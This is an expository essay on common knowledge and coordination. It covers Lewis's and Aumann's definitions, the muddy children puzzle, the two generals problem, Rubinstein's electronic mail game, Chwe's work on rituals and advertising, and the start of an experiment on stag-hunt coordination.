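# Common knowledge and coordination: from Lewis and Aumann to public statements on AI risk

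## What common knowledge is: two games, two definitions and the muddy children

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone know the fact. Philosophers, economists, linguists and computer scientists use the idea of common knowledge to explain how people and machines coordinate.

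An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows the difference between mutual and common knowledge. Each student in a class arrives already knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late. The students have mutual knowledge of this, yet each may think that she is the only one who knows. Then one of them says aloud that Peter told him he would be late again. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is level one, each further "everyone knows that" in front of the fact adds a level, and common knowledge includes every level.

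David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what to expect of each other. Thomas Schelling studied people who must guess one another's guesses in 1960, and Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge in a 1967 report. Most later writers start from two definitions, one from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) and the other from the mathematician Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

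### Two games that differ in one number

Whether it matters that a fact is common knowledge depends on what people could gain or lose by acting on it. Lewis borrows a story from Rousseau in which hunters who go after a stag together will all eat well, but the stag escapes if even one of them runs off after a rabbit. Anyone can catch a rabbit alone, but it makes a poor meal. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a version for two people, each gets 3 if both act, a person who acts alone gets 0, and a person who holds back gets 1 whatever the other does.

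Changing one number turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If a person who holds back while the other acts receives 4 instead of 1, each does better by holding back no matter what the other does, though both prefer acting together to holding back together.

| Your payoff | The other acts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: you act | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: you hold back | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: you act | 3 | 0 |
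| Prisoner's dilemma: you hold back | 4 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other person acts. In both games, acting brings 3q on average. In the stag hunt, holding back always brings 1, so acting is worthwhile if 3q ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back brings 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1 on average. This is 1 more than acting brings, whatever the value of q, so no belief about the other person can make acting worthwhile.

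Lewis measures how hard it is to coordinate in a game by how much confidence in the other players it requires, which rises quickly with their number. Suppose ten hunters must all take part, and each thinks the other nine will turn up independently, all with the same probability. That probability must be about 0.89 for the chance that all nine turn up to reach 1/3. Lewis also imagines a millionaire who will share his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him ten dollars, but will keep the money if even one does not, and says he would not send his own ten dollars.

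These expectations depend on what each hunter thinks the other knows. Suppose two hunters, Alice and Bob, have separately found fresh tracks, so both know there is a stag to hunt. If Alice thinks Bob missed the tracks, she expects him to go after rabbits and does the same. If she knows he saw them but thinks he believes she missed them, she still expects him to go after rabbits, because he will expect her to do so. A serious enough doubt at any level of these beliefs about each other's beliefs can therefore affect the choice. Common knowledge of the tracks would remove every such doubt, but it would not settle what the hunters do, because the stag hunt has two equilibria, or combinations of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both catch rabbits. A promise or a habit may lead the pair to choose the stag.

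In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the other person better can even prevent cooperation. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help to harvest it. Once the farmer whose corn ripens first has been helped, he has nothing to gain by helping in return. His neighbour can work this out from what she knows about him, so she does not help him, and much of the corn rots. Changing the result would require changing the payoffs, for instance through a penalty for holding back or the prospect of many more harvests together.

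### Lewis: a state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe

Lewis came to the subject from a puzzle about language. People commonly say that words mean what they do by convention, but W. V. Quine had objected that conventions are agreements, and that people could hardly have agreed on their first language without already having one. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. For example, in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or both waited, they could not reconnect. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, though the opposite practice would have worked nearly as well.

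In Lewis's first, rough definition, a convention is a regularity in behavior that everyone in a recurring coordination problem follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. Past conformity leads people to expect more of it, which gives them a reason to conform again. A convention need not be a good one. If Rousseau's hunters always split up and catch rabbits, that is also a convention, because no hunter gains by going after a stag alone.

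Lewis added common knowledge to the definition to exclude coordination that depends on false beliefs. For example, two people might each go to their usual meeting place because each thinks the other is an automaton who goes there mindlessly. They meet, but Lewis did not want to count this as a convention. Even if both correct that mistake, they might make a similar one at the next level, where each thinks that the other takes *her* for an automaton. Only common knowledge rules out such mistakes at every level. Whether conventions require common knowledge is still disputed.

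Lewis's definition of common knowledge, which Vromen (2023) sets out and examines in *Reasoning with reasons*, starts from the situation people are in. A fact is common knowledge in a population if a state of affairs holds that meets three conditions. Lewis calls such a state of affairs a basis. First, everyone has reason to believe that it holds. Second, it indicates to everyone that all the others have reason to believe this too. Third, it indicates the fact to everyone. A state of affairs "indicates" something to you if having reason to believe that the state of affairs holds would give you reason to believe the other thing.

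In the class, the basis is the student's remark, made in front of everybody. Alice heard it, so she has reason to believe that Peter will be late. She saw Bob hear it too, and she assumes that he draws the same conclusions she does, so she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that Peter will be late. Bob can reason the same way about her, and she has reason to believe that too. Repeating this reasoning adds one level each time, without anyone having to observe anything more. The argument depends on people having reason to think that they share standards of inference and background information. Vromen points out that Lewis never proved the step that relies on this, and that one has to take it as an axiom or derive it from other assumptions.

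Lewis's infinite hierarchy consists of reasons to believe. Alice need not form more than the first few of the beliefs that these reasons support, so the familiar objection that finite minds cannot hold an infinite hierarchy applies less to Lewis's definition than to definitions in terms of knowledge. But reasons can mislead, since Peter may still turn up on time. Lewis himself wrote in 1978 that "common knowledge" was an unfortunate name, because what people have reason to believe in this way may not be true.

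### Aumann: partitions and chains of possibility

Aumann represents what a person knows by dividing the possible states of the world into cells, each containing states she cannot tell apart. This division is her information partition. An event is a set of states, and she knows the event when every state in her current cell belongs to it.

Suppose someone has drawn a number from 1 to 5. Alice's cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5}, and Bob's are {1}, {2,3}, {4} and {5}. The number drawn is 1, and the event is {1,2,3}, meaning that the number is at most 3.

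Alice's cell is {1,2} and Bob's is {1}. Both cells lie inside the event, so both of them know it. Alice also knows that Bob knows it, because even if the number is 2, his cell is {2,3}, which is still inside the event. Bob knows that Alice knows it, because he can see that the number is 1 and that her cell must be {1,2}. The third level fails, because Alice does not know that Bob knows that she knows it. For all she can tell, the number is 2. In that case Bob could not rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Alice's cell would be {3,4}, which is not entirely inside the event.

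Checking levels one at a time would never end if they all held, so Aumann's definition uses a single check. Overlapping cells of the two partitions are merged until no cell of either person straddles a boundary. This gives the finest common coarsening of the two partitions, and here its cells are {1,2,3,4} and {5}. The merged cell that contains the true state includes every state that a chain of "for all she knows, for all he knows" can reach from it. Here, Alice cannot tell 1 from 2, Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, and Alice cannot tell 3 from 4. An event is common knowledge when this merged cell lies wholly inside the event. The cell is {1,2,3,4}, so "at most 4" is common knowledge but "at most 3" is not. Aumann proved that this check always gives the same answer as checking every level.

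Chains of this kind can be long, and his definition and Lewis's treat them differently. In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) discuss a case from the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, can clearly see each other and a toy sailboat with a 300 cm mast. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the mast is too short, pays $100. This is a stag hunt in which pressing is worthwhile once q reaches 1/11, and it seems absurd that two sensible people should hesitate. Yet eyesight has a margin of error, say 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 290 cm to Columba, in which case, for all she knows, it looks 280 cm to him. Twenty steps bring the chain down to 100 cm, so the contestants lack common knowledge, in the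 sense of endless levels, that the mast is tall enough. Bozdag and Roy argue that common knowledge in Lewis's sense can survive, because a person may have good reason to believe something without having ruled out every alternative. They assume, without arguing for it, that the scene on the stage is a suitable basis for such knowledge. Still, the case is a problem for the view that people act together only when they have every level of knowledge.

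Aumann needed his definition for a theorem about disagreement. If two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities are equal, even if they are based on different information. The shared starting point, called a common prior, is a strong assumption, since it implies that people's probabilities differ only because they have learned different things.

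Mutual knowledge of the two probabilities would not be enough to ensure agreement, as Aumann shows with an example that has four equally likely states. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. The event is {1,4} and the true state is 1, so Alice gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, but they still disagree. The probabilities are not common knowledge, because Bob cannot rule out state 3, in which Alice would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Aumann admitted that people who respect one another's opinions do disagree heartily, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

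### The muddy children

In the class, Peter's lateness became common knowledge through a remark that told no one anything new. A well-known puzzle shows how much effect such a remark can have. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, take their version from the logician Jon Barwise. Some children have got mud on their foreheads while playing. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy," and then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows that she is muddy. The children are observant, truthful and good at reasoning, and they all answer at the same time.

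Suppose three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, are all muddy. Each sees two muddy foreheads, so each knows before the father speaks that at least one child is muddy. Each also knows that the others know this, since Alice, for example, can see that Bob sees Carol's muddy forehead. But the third level of knowledge is missing, because Alice does not know whether she herself is muddy. If she were clean, Bob would see mud only on Carol and would think he might be clean too. If he were also clean, Carol would see no mud at all. So Alice cannot rule out that Bob considers it possible that Carol does not know anyone is muddy.

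The children learn nothing new about the foreheads from the father's statement. But they all hear it and see one another hear it, so they now have the missing level of knowledge and all the higher ones. Three children can have eight combinations of clean and muddy foreheads, and they rule out combinations step by step from what they hear in public.

| What everyone hears | Combinations that drop out | Combinations left |
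|---|---|---|
| "At least one of you is muddy" | The one with no muddy child | 7 |
| First round: all say "I don't know" | The three with one muddy child | 4 |
| Second round: all say "I don't know" | The three with two muddy children | 1 |
| Third round: all say "I know" | None | 1 |

If only one child were muddy, she would see two clean foreheads and know at once that the father meant her. Nobody speaks up in the first round, so at least two children are muddy. If exactly two were muddy, each of them would see only one muddy forehead and work out from the silence in the first round that her own was muddy too. Nobody speaks up in the second round either, so all three are muddy, and in the third round they all know it.

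The children learn nothing new about whose foreheads are muddy from the first round of answers, just as they learned nothing new about this from the father's statement. Alice could have predicted every answer, because she sees that Bob and Carol can each see at least one muddy forehead. She learns that her own forehead is muddy from the second round, since Bob and Carol would have answered differently had she been clean. But she can draw that conclusion only because the first round made it common knowledge that at least two foreheads were muddy.

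Without the father's statement, the children could not work any of this out. All eight combinations would still be possible, and each child would be unable to tell apart two of them, one in which she is clean and one in which she is muddy. She would say "I don't know" in any of the eight, so her answer would rule none of them out. Halpern and Moses prove that the children would go on giving this answer forever. They also show that, with k muddy children, the group has level k − 1 knowledge that someone is muddy before the father speaks, and that the muddy children need level k to work out that they are muddy.

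It wouldn't help either if the father told each child the same thing privately, without the others noticing. The announcement has to be public, so that the children hear it together and see each other hear it. They also have to trust the father, with good reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the children are diners with barbecue sauce on their faces and the father is a cook. Its *Notes to Common Knowledge* add that if the cook made his announcement as a prank when all the faces were clean, and the diners believed him, they would all reach for a napkin at once.

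Public and private telling also differ in how well they help people coordinate. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses Daniel Greco's game in which students win ten dollars each if, without conferring, they all write down the name of the same US state, other than the one they are in. If the professor first mentions to the whole class that she grew up in Maine, the students have an obvious answer. If she whispers it to each of them and adds that she is telling no one else, they all know it, but it doesn't help them coordinate. She can whisper more, for instance that she has told everyone but that each of the other students thinks no one else was told. This adds a level of knowledge, but the fact is still not out in the open. Many philosophers conclude that no finite number of levels amounts to openness. Lederman is less sure, because whispers like these are strange and hard to follow,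 and their strangeness might explain the difference between whispering and announcing just as well as a missing level would.

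## Two generals and unreliable messengers: why private messages fall short

The father of the muddy children could speak to all of them at once, but people who are far apart have to send messages, which can get lost. The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the best-known problem of this kind in 1978. Two generals, Alice and Bob, are camped on hilltops on either side of a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same time they will win, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure the other will too. Their only link is a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may lose his way or be captured. On this night, he always gets through. How long will it take the generals to arrange an attack?

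Two generals who communicate only by unreliable messenger can never be sure that they will attack together. Suppose Alice writes "Let's attack at dawn" and Bob receives the message. Alice doesn't know that he has it, and he won't attack without it, so she waits for an acknowledgement. Bob sends one and it arrives, but he doesn't know that, and he knows Alice won't attack without it, so he waits for her to acknowledge his acknowledgement. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge, and whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

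Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough to coordinate an attack. Suppose the generals follow a rule for when to attack, under which neither ever attacks alone. If no message arrives, Bob hears of no plan and nobody attacks, so zero messages are not enough. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. The other general would then have to attack too, without having received it, because neither ever attacks alone. But then k messages would be enough, which contradicts the assumption. So if k messages are not enough, k + 1 are not enough either, and since zero messages are not enough, no number is.

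The muddy children needed only as many levels of knowledge as there were muddy foreheads. For the generals, no finite level will do.

### Lost messages and late messages

Halpern and Moses, who were interested in networks of computers, derive the generals' failure from two broader results. One is that guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge. If the generals' rule is reliable, a general who is attacking can conclude that the other is attacking too. So whenever both attack, both know that both are attacking. Since this is true every time they attack, they also know that they both know it, and so on through all the levels.

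The other result is that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if two nights begin in the same way, with the same clock readings, and messages get through on one night but none do on the other, exactly the same facts are common knowledge on both. If the generals share a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but this would happen without any messages. An attack cannot become common knowledge in this way, because generals who hear nothing do not attack.

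Even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time, no rule can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. But if they don't need a guarantee and messages are likely enough to arrive, they can easily find a rule that makes it very probable that both attack.

Uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose messages take either no time at all or exactly one second, and both generals know this. Alice sends Bob an undated message at noon. One second later, she knows that he has it. Bob can't tell whether the message reached him at once, so he has to wait a second after receiving it before he knows that she knows he has it. Since it may have reached him one second after noon, Alice has to wait until two seconds after noon to be sure that he knows this. Every further round of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second.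 If the uncertainty were only a millionth of a second, they would get through a million rounds in a second, but they would never finish, because common knowledge requires infinitely many.

Delay alone would not prevent common knowledge. If Alice sent a message at noon and messages always took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge one second later that she had sent it. The same would be true if she wrote the time on it and they had a shared clock. But a fact has to become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant, since anyone who shares in common knowledge also knows that it is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses accept the awkward consequence that even the father's announcement does not strictly create common knowledge, because the children cannot be certain that they all took in his words at exactly the same moment.

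They therefore propose weaker states of knowledge, which real systems can reach.

| State | When people come to know the fact | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge within an interval | All within, say, one second of each other | Actions at most one second apart |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each at some time, with no limit | Actions that everyone takes sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each at the same reading of her own clock | Actions tied to a clock reading or to a stage of a procedure |

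In each case the condition applies at every level, so people come to know about each other's knowledge in the same way. People can also safely act as if they had full common knowledge, provided nothing they could ever observe would show them otherwise. The muddy children can do this if they will never find out that one of them heard the father a moment late. But acting too early can be risky. When the sites of a distributed database record a transaction at slightly different times, their histories briefly conflict, and anything that relies on them during that period may go wrong.

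Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, change the definition of common knowledge instead. Under the traditional definition, they point out, small variations in internet delay prevent any new idea raised in an online meeting from becoming common knowledge by the end of it. Their definition ties each person's knowledge to an event that person observes. Suppose a carrier pigeon always delivers its note, but takes between seven and eight hours. When the sender releases the pigeon, she knows that the receiver will know what the note says when it arrives. When it arrives, the receiver knows that the sender knew this when she released it, and so on without end. Under the new definition, the note's content is common knowledge between them, even though the release and the arrival are hours apart.

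This works only if, in every possible course of events, the release and the arrival either both happen or both fail to happen. Guaranteed delivery is both necessary and sufficient for that. Gonczarowski and Moses imagine generals who want to attack at sundown, need an hour to prepare and have no accurate clocks. Around noon, one general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive within one to two hours. Traditional common knowledge would not arise before sundown, which is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, one general can begin preparing when she sends the emissary, and the other can begin when the emissary arrives. If the emissary might never arrive, the new definition doesn't help either.

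### The electronic mail game

Gray's generals insist on certainty, which people seldom do. But the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that unreliable messages can also prevent coordination between people who are willing to take a reasonable risk.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner where their favorite chef is cooking. He is at branch A of a restaurant with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi learns which. Each of them gets 2 if they meet where he is and 0 if they meet at the other branch. Someone who goes to A alone also gets 0, but someone who goes to B alone gets −4 because of a steep parking fee. If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could always meet there and each get 2. Without communication, their best plan is always to go to A, which gives each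 of them 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 on average.

Lizzi's computer emails Joanna only if the chef is at B. The two computers then automatically confirm every message, including the confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. An exchange averages 100 messages, and each woman can see how many her own computer has sent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* begins with the cases in which a computer has sent nothing. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, the chef is at A, and she goes there. If Joanna's has sent nothing, either the chef is at A (probability 0.51) or he is at B and the email got lost (probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The first is about a hundred times more likely, so Joanna goes to A too.

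Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one email and received no reply. She knows that the chef is at B. Either her email got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The probability that her own email got lost is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.5025. If it did, Joanna has heard nothing and goes to A. Even if Joanna is certain to go to B when the email arrives, Lizzi can expect at most 2 × 0.4975 − 4 × 0.5025 ≈ −1.02 from going to B. Going to A gives her 0, so she goes to A.

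This determines what Joanna should do after one unanswered reply, which determines what Lizzi should do after two messages, and so on.

| Whose computer, and messages sent | What may have happened | Probability that the other goes to A | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joanna's, 0 | Lizzi sent nothing, or her first message got lost | At least 0.99 | A |
| Lizzi's, 1 | Her first message got lost, or Joanna's first did | At least 0.5025 | A |
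| Joanna's, 1 | Her first message got lost, or Lizzi's second did | At least 0.5025 | A |
| Lizzi's, 2 | Her second message got lost, or Joanna's second did | At least 0.5025 | A |

However many messages arrive, both women go to A and get the same 1.02 they would have got without email. Rubinstein noted that this is counterintuitive, since one would expect somebody whose screen shows 17 messages to go to B.

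The result holds only if the payoffs make going to B a bad bet at roughly even odds. In this game, going to B is worthwhile only if the other person goes there with probability at least 2/3, and an unanswered message leaves that probability at 0.4975 or less. More generally, the loss from going to B alone must be more than 0.99 times the gain from meeting the chef there. If the loss were 1 instead of 4, Lizzi could expect up to 0.49 from going to B after one unanswered email, and the argument would fail. It would also fail in a stag hunt if acting were worthwhile once the other person's probability of acting reached 1/3.

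The argument also depends on Lizzi going to A when the chef is there. The payoffs don't quite ensure this, because if Joanna always went to B, Lizzi would lose nothing by always going there too. Finally, each woman must be confident that the other will follow the reasoning through.

Within these limits, the result is fairly robust. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, extends the result to more realistic message timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together.

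### Why fewer confirmations can work better

Lizzi and Joanna would do much better if they switched off the confirmations. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends its one email and gets no reply. If Lizzi goes to B whenever the chef is there, her expected payoff on those days is 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94. Joanna goes to B if she receives the email, knowing that Lizzi will be there. Averaged over all days, Lizzi gets about 1.97 and Joanna about 1.99, although they never have more than mutual knowledge of where the chef is.

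In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet accounted for such cases with common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge in which "believes with probability at least p" replaces "knows" at every level. Suppose Alice and Bob each hear a radio broadcast with probability 0.99, independently. If Alice hears it, she is 99% sure that Bob did too, and therefore that both of them did. The same is true of Bob, so whenever both hear the broadcast, both are 99% sure that both heard it.

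The doubts don't compound from one level to the next. If both heard the broadcast, both are 99% sure that both heard it. Anyone who is 99% sure that both heard it must therefore be at least 99% sure that both are 99% sure, and the same step leads to every higher level. So whenever both hear the broadcast, it is common 0.99-belief that both did. If they heard that the chef was at B, each could expect 1.94 from going there.

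Automatic confirmations destroy this because a missing reply suggests that a message was lost. However long the exchange lasts, each woman's last message goes unanswered, and she thinks it slightly more likely than not that this message got lost. So it is never common p-belief that the chef is at B, for any p above one half. Monderer and Samet distinguish between judging a plan beforehand and judging it once the messages are in. Before any messages go out, a plan to go to B whenever the first email arrives looks almost perfect, because Lizzi could gain only about 0.01 on average by backing out when she gets no reply. But once her email has gone unanswered, she would gain about 1 by backing out.

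Who communicates with whom can matter more than how much they communicate. In a model by Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part in total. Each knows how willing her own contacts are, and everyone knows who is in contact with whom. If the four are linked in a square, nobody revolts, because each person knows of three who are willing, including herself, but can't be sure that her neighbours know of three. If three are linked in a triangle and the fourth is linked to just one of them, the number of links is the same, but the three in the triangle revolt because their willingness is common knowledge among them.

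### Barwise's three views

The broadcast supports beliefs at every level at once, whereas the emails add levels one by one. In 1988, the logician Jon Barwise distinguished three views of common knowledge that help explain this difference.

On one view, common knowledge is simply the infinite list of levels. This explains why a doubt at any level can matter, but not how anyone could get to the end of the list.

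On another view, common knowledge is a single state that refers to itself. As Halpern and Moses put it, after the father speaks, the children are in a state S in which each child knows both that someone is muddy and that S holds. If E means "everyone knows" and m means "someone is muddy", then S = E(m and S). Common knowledge is the most inclusive state that satisfies this equation, which mathematicians call its greatest fixed point. Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for S produces the whole list, so the children can acquire all the levels in one step.

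The remaining view begins with the situation that people share. Gilbert Harman described common knowledge this way, informally, in 1977. Suppose a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says it was his fault. Both already knew that, but now they are in a setting where both have heard him say it, and both know they are in that setting. Their shared setting explains where the self-referring state comes from and why it is so hard to reproduce by letter.

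Under the usual assumptions about knowledge, the list and the fixed point are equivalent, but for weaker states they can differ. Suppose the generals keep acknowledging each other's messages forever and every message arrives. They will eventually reach any finite number of levels of knowledge that Alice favors an attack. Yet Halpern and Moses show that they never have eventual common knowledge of it in the self-referring sense, which is the sense that matters for action.

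### Does common knowledge ever occur?

In "Uncommon Knowledge" (2018), the philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge of anything. He extends the chain of small errors in his toy sailboat case to every source of public information, arguing that nobody can compare exactly how things seem to her with how they seem to someone else. Immerman replied in 2021 that such chains often have gaps. If the contestants know that thieves have taken every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm, the chain cannot pass through those heights. This protects common knowledge in some cases, but only if people know about a suitable gap.

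A simpler argument for scepticism doesn't depend on a chain of small errors. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is. So the fact isn't common knowledge if even one person can't completely rule out that somebody wasn't listening, and people can seldom rule that out.

Small doubts of this kind don't rule out common p-belief, which can also explain why the contestants should press their buttons. Suppose that masts of all heights are about equally likely and that people overestimate height as often as they underestimate it. If both contestants plan to press when the mast looks taller than 150 cm, someone to whom it looks barely taller than that will think there is about a one-half probability that the other will press. Pressing is worthwhile if that probability is at least 1/11, so neither has reason to hesitate, and at 300 cm each can be certain that the other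 will press. With the payoffs of the dinner game, which require a probability of 2/3, the doubt at 150 cm would be enough to stop them, and it would spread to taller masts just as it does in the emails. Common p-belief is therefore an answer to the sceptic only when the payoffs make acting worthwhile despite the remaining doubts.

Lederman thinks the paradoxes come from assuming that everyone's rationality is common knowledge, so they don't show that people can't coordinate. If Lizzi thinks it likely enough that Joanna will go to B even when the odds are against it, going to B can be Lizzi's best choice, and the two can meet there after a few messages. Thomason objected in 2021 that one should look instead at how people actually deliberate and come to share attitudes.

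Another reply draws on Lewis, who required only that people have reason to believe each thing on the list. A waiter's apology at the table gives both people such reasons even if there is a slight chance that the guest misheard. This allows for ordinary doubt but doesn't settle how strong the reasons must be to be worth acting on. Paternotte uses common p-belief to address this, and argues that a limited number of messages would be enough for the generals to have common knowledge in this ordinary sense. However, the result becomes less robust as the group grows. If 100 people each hear a broadcast with probability 0.99, independently, someone who hears it can be only about 37% sure that all the others did.

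## Ceremonies, broadcasts and experiments: how people reach common knowledge in practice

The larger a group is, the harder it is for its members to be sure that everyone has heard the news. Public ceremonies help solve this problem, as Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001). A ceremony conveys a message and lets each person see what the rest of the audience knows.

In Chwe's main example, Alice and Bob work together and take the same bus home. The crowd on the bus has separated them when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does, and they have to decide separately whether to get off. If Alice can't see Bob, she stays on, since he may be asleep. If she sees him look up but can't tell whether he has spotted her, she still stays on, because he may think she missed the shout. But if their eyes meet as the friend shouts, they immediately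 have common knowledge of the invitation, meaning that each knows the other heard it, each knows the other knows this, and so on.

The number of levels they need depends on what they want. If Bob's girlfriend is the one shouting, and he will get off whatever Alice does, Alice only needs to know that he heard.

### Circles, refrains and dances

People in a crowd can't all make eye contact, but people sitting in a circle come close. Chwe finds inward-facing circles in the festivals of the French Revolution and in the kivas of the prehistoric American Southwest, which were round, partly underground rooms for village rituals. The architect of the city hall in Fort Worth, Texas, chose circular seating so that members of the public could see each other as well as the council. Chwe's explanation is that everyone in a circle can check that the others are paying attention, which is more practical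 than the common explanation that a circle symbolizes unity. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, is more cautious. Musicians in a circle can all see that they are visible to each other, but this leaves open whether they have common knowledge in the strict sense.

Chwe explains the repetitiveness of ritual language in a similar way. Repeating a line makes each listener more likely to catch it, and a listener who notices the repetition also learns that the others have probably caught it. A fixed order of words helps too, because someone whose attention wanders can still work out what everybody else heard. In a group dance, anyone who stops paying attention spoils the pattern, and the other dancers notice at once.

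Other scholars attribute the power of ritual to the excitement of rhythm or the emotions of being in a crowd. Chwe accepts that both can matter. But rhythm could also excite people who are alone, and some ceremonies have no crowd. At Passover, Jewish families hold the seder in their own homes, knowing that many others are doing the same. These are reasons to think common knowledge plays some part in ritual, but we can't tell from them how large that part is.

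### What advertisers pay for a shared audience

Chwe drew evidence from television advertising. Apple launched the Macintosh with a commercial during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer could easily exchange data only with other Macintoshes, and it would have little software if few people bought it, so buyers had reason to care how many others would buy one. The Super Bowl is the most popular regular broadcast in the United States, so viewers knew that a huge number of others were seeing the commercial too. Between 1989 and 2000, Super Bowl advertisers ran 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries and breakfast cereals.

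Football fans may simply drink a lot of beer, so Chwe also studied ordinary programs. His data cover 119 brands that advertised on ABC, CBS and NBC in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He calls a good "social" if people are more likely to buy it when more others do. He couldn't measure this directly, so he classed as social computers and anything people usually consume with others from outside their household. This gave him 18 social brands: 13 beers, two computer brands, Domino's Pizza, Gallo wine and, less obviously, the US Army. The advertising prices are estimates by the ratings company Nielsen, based on information from the networks.

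| | 18 social brands | 101 other brands |
|---|---|---|
| Average audience per commercial | 7.1 million households | 5.6 million households |
| Average cost per thousand households | $10.20 | $5.40 |

Most of this price difference reflects who was watching. When Chwe corrected only for time of year, social brands paid $4.29 more per thousand households. When he also corrected for viewers' age, sex, income and region, and for the number of different households each campaign reached in a month, the premium fell to $1.17, or about 20%. Larger audiences also cost more per household. With the same corrections, an extra 2.6 million households raised the price per thousand by 10 to 15%.

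Chwe considered several other explanations for the premium. Popular programs may reach people who rarely watch television, but social brands paid more whether their campaigns reached many households or few. Social brands also advertise more heavily, which might force them to buy expensive slots. Yet some of the other brands spent as much in total and paid far less per household. Viewers may remember commercials better when they like the program, or networks may have more bargaining power when selling slots in their biggest hits. Either would explain why popular programs cost more per viewer, but not why beer companies would favor them more than detergent companies do.

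The sample is the weak point because 13 of the 18 social brands are beers, and Chwe concedes that he may have found something specific to beer drinkers. He also concedes that an advertiser may want publicity for reasons unrelated to coordination. Master Lock, for example, advertised at the Super Bowl for twenty years in a row. Padlock buyers don't much care whether others buy the same lock, but they want burglars to have heard that it is tough.

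Later research on sales points to a different mechanism. Hartmann and Klapper (2015) found in *Super Bowl Ads* that Super Bowl commercials could significantly increase revenue from beer and soda, although much of the gain disappeared when two major soda brands both advertised. They concluded that the commercials create an association between the brand and watching sports. According to INFORMS's *Are Super Bowl ads worth it*, a Budweiser commercial raised sales again during later sporting events. A viewer can form such an association without thinking about the rest of the audience. But people often watch sports with friends and may choose a beer they expect their friends to like, so these results don't rule out Chwe's explanation.

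### Bakers, butchers and a loudspeaker

Chwe argues that people on a bus or at a ceremony don't have to think through many levels of knowledge, because they know from experience which situations usually create common knowledge. This can go wrong in an unfamiliar setting. At a Xerox research laboratory where video links connected the offices, a psychologist and her colleague were both changing for jujitsu when he hung his jacket over his camera. She could no longer see him, so she assumed that he couldn't see her. That would have been true face to face, but he could still see her over the video link.

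Psychologists have tested whether people treat public information differently. In 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published a set of experiments on cooperation that benefits both sides, which psychologists had paid little attention to before then, according to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants imagined that they were bakers who could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would be profitable only if the butcher made hot dogs, which he would do only if the price was high enough. This makes the game a stag hunt, and the experimenters varied what the baker and the butcher knew about the price.

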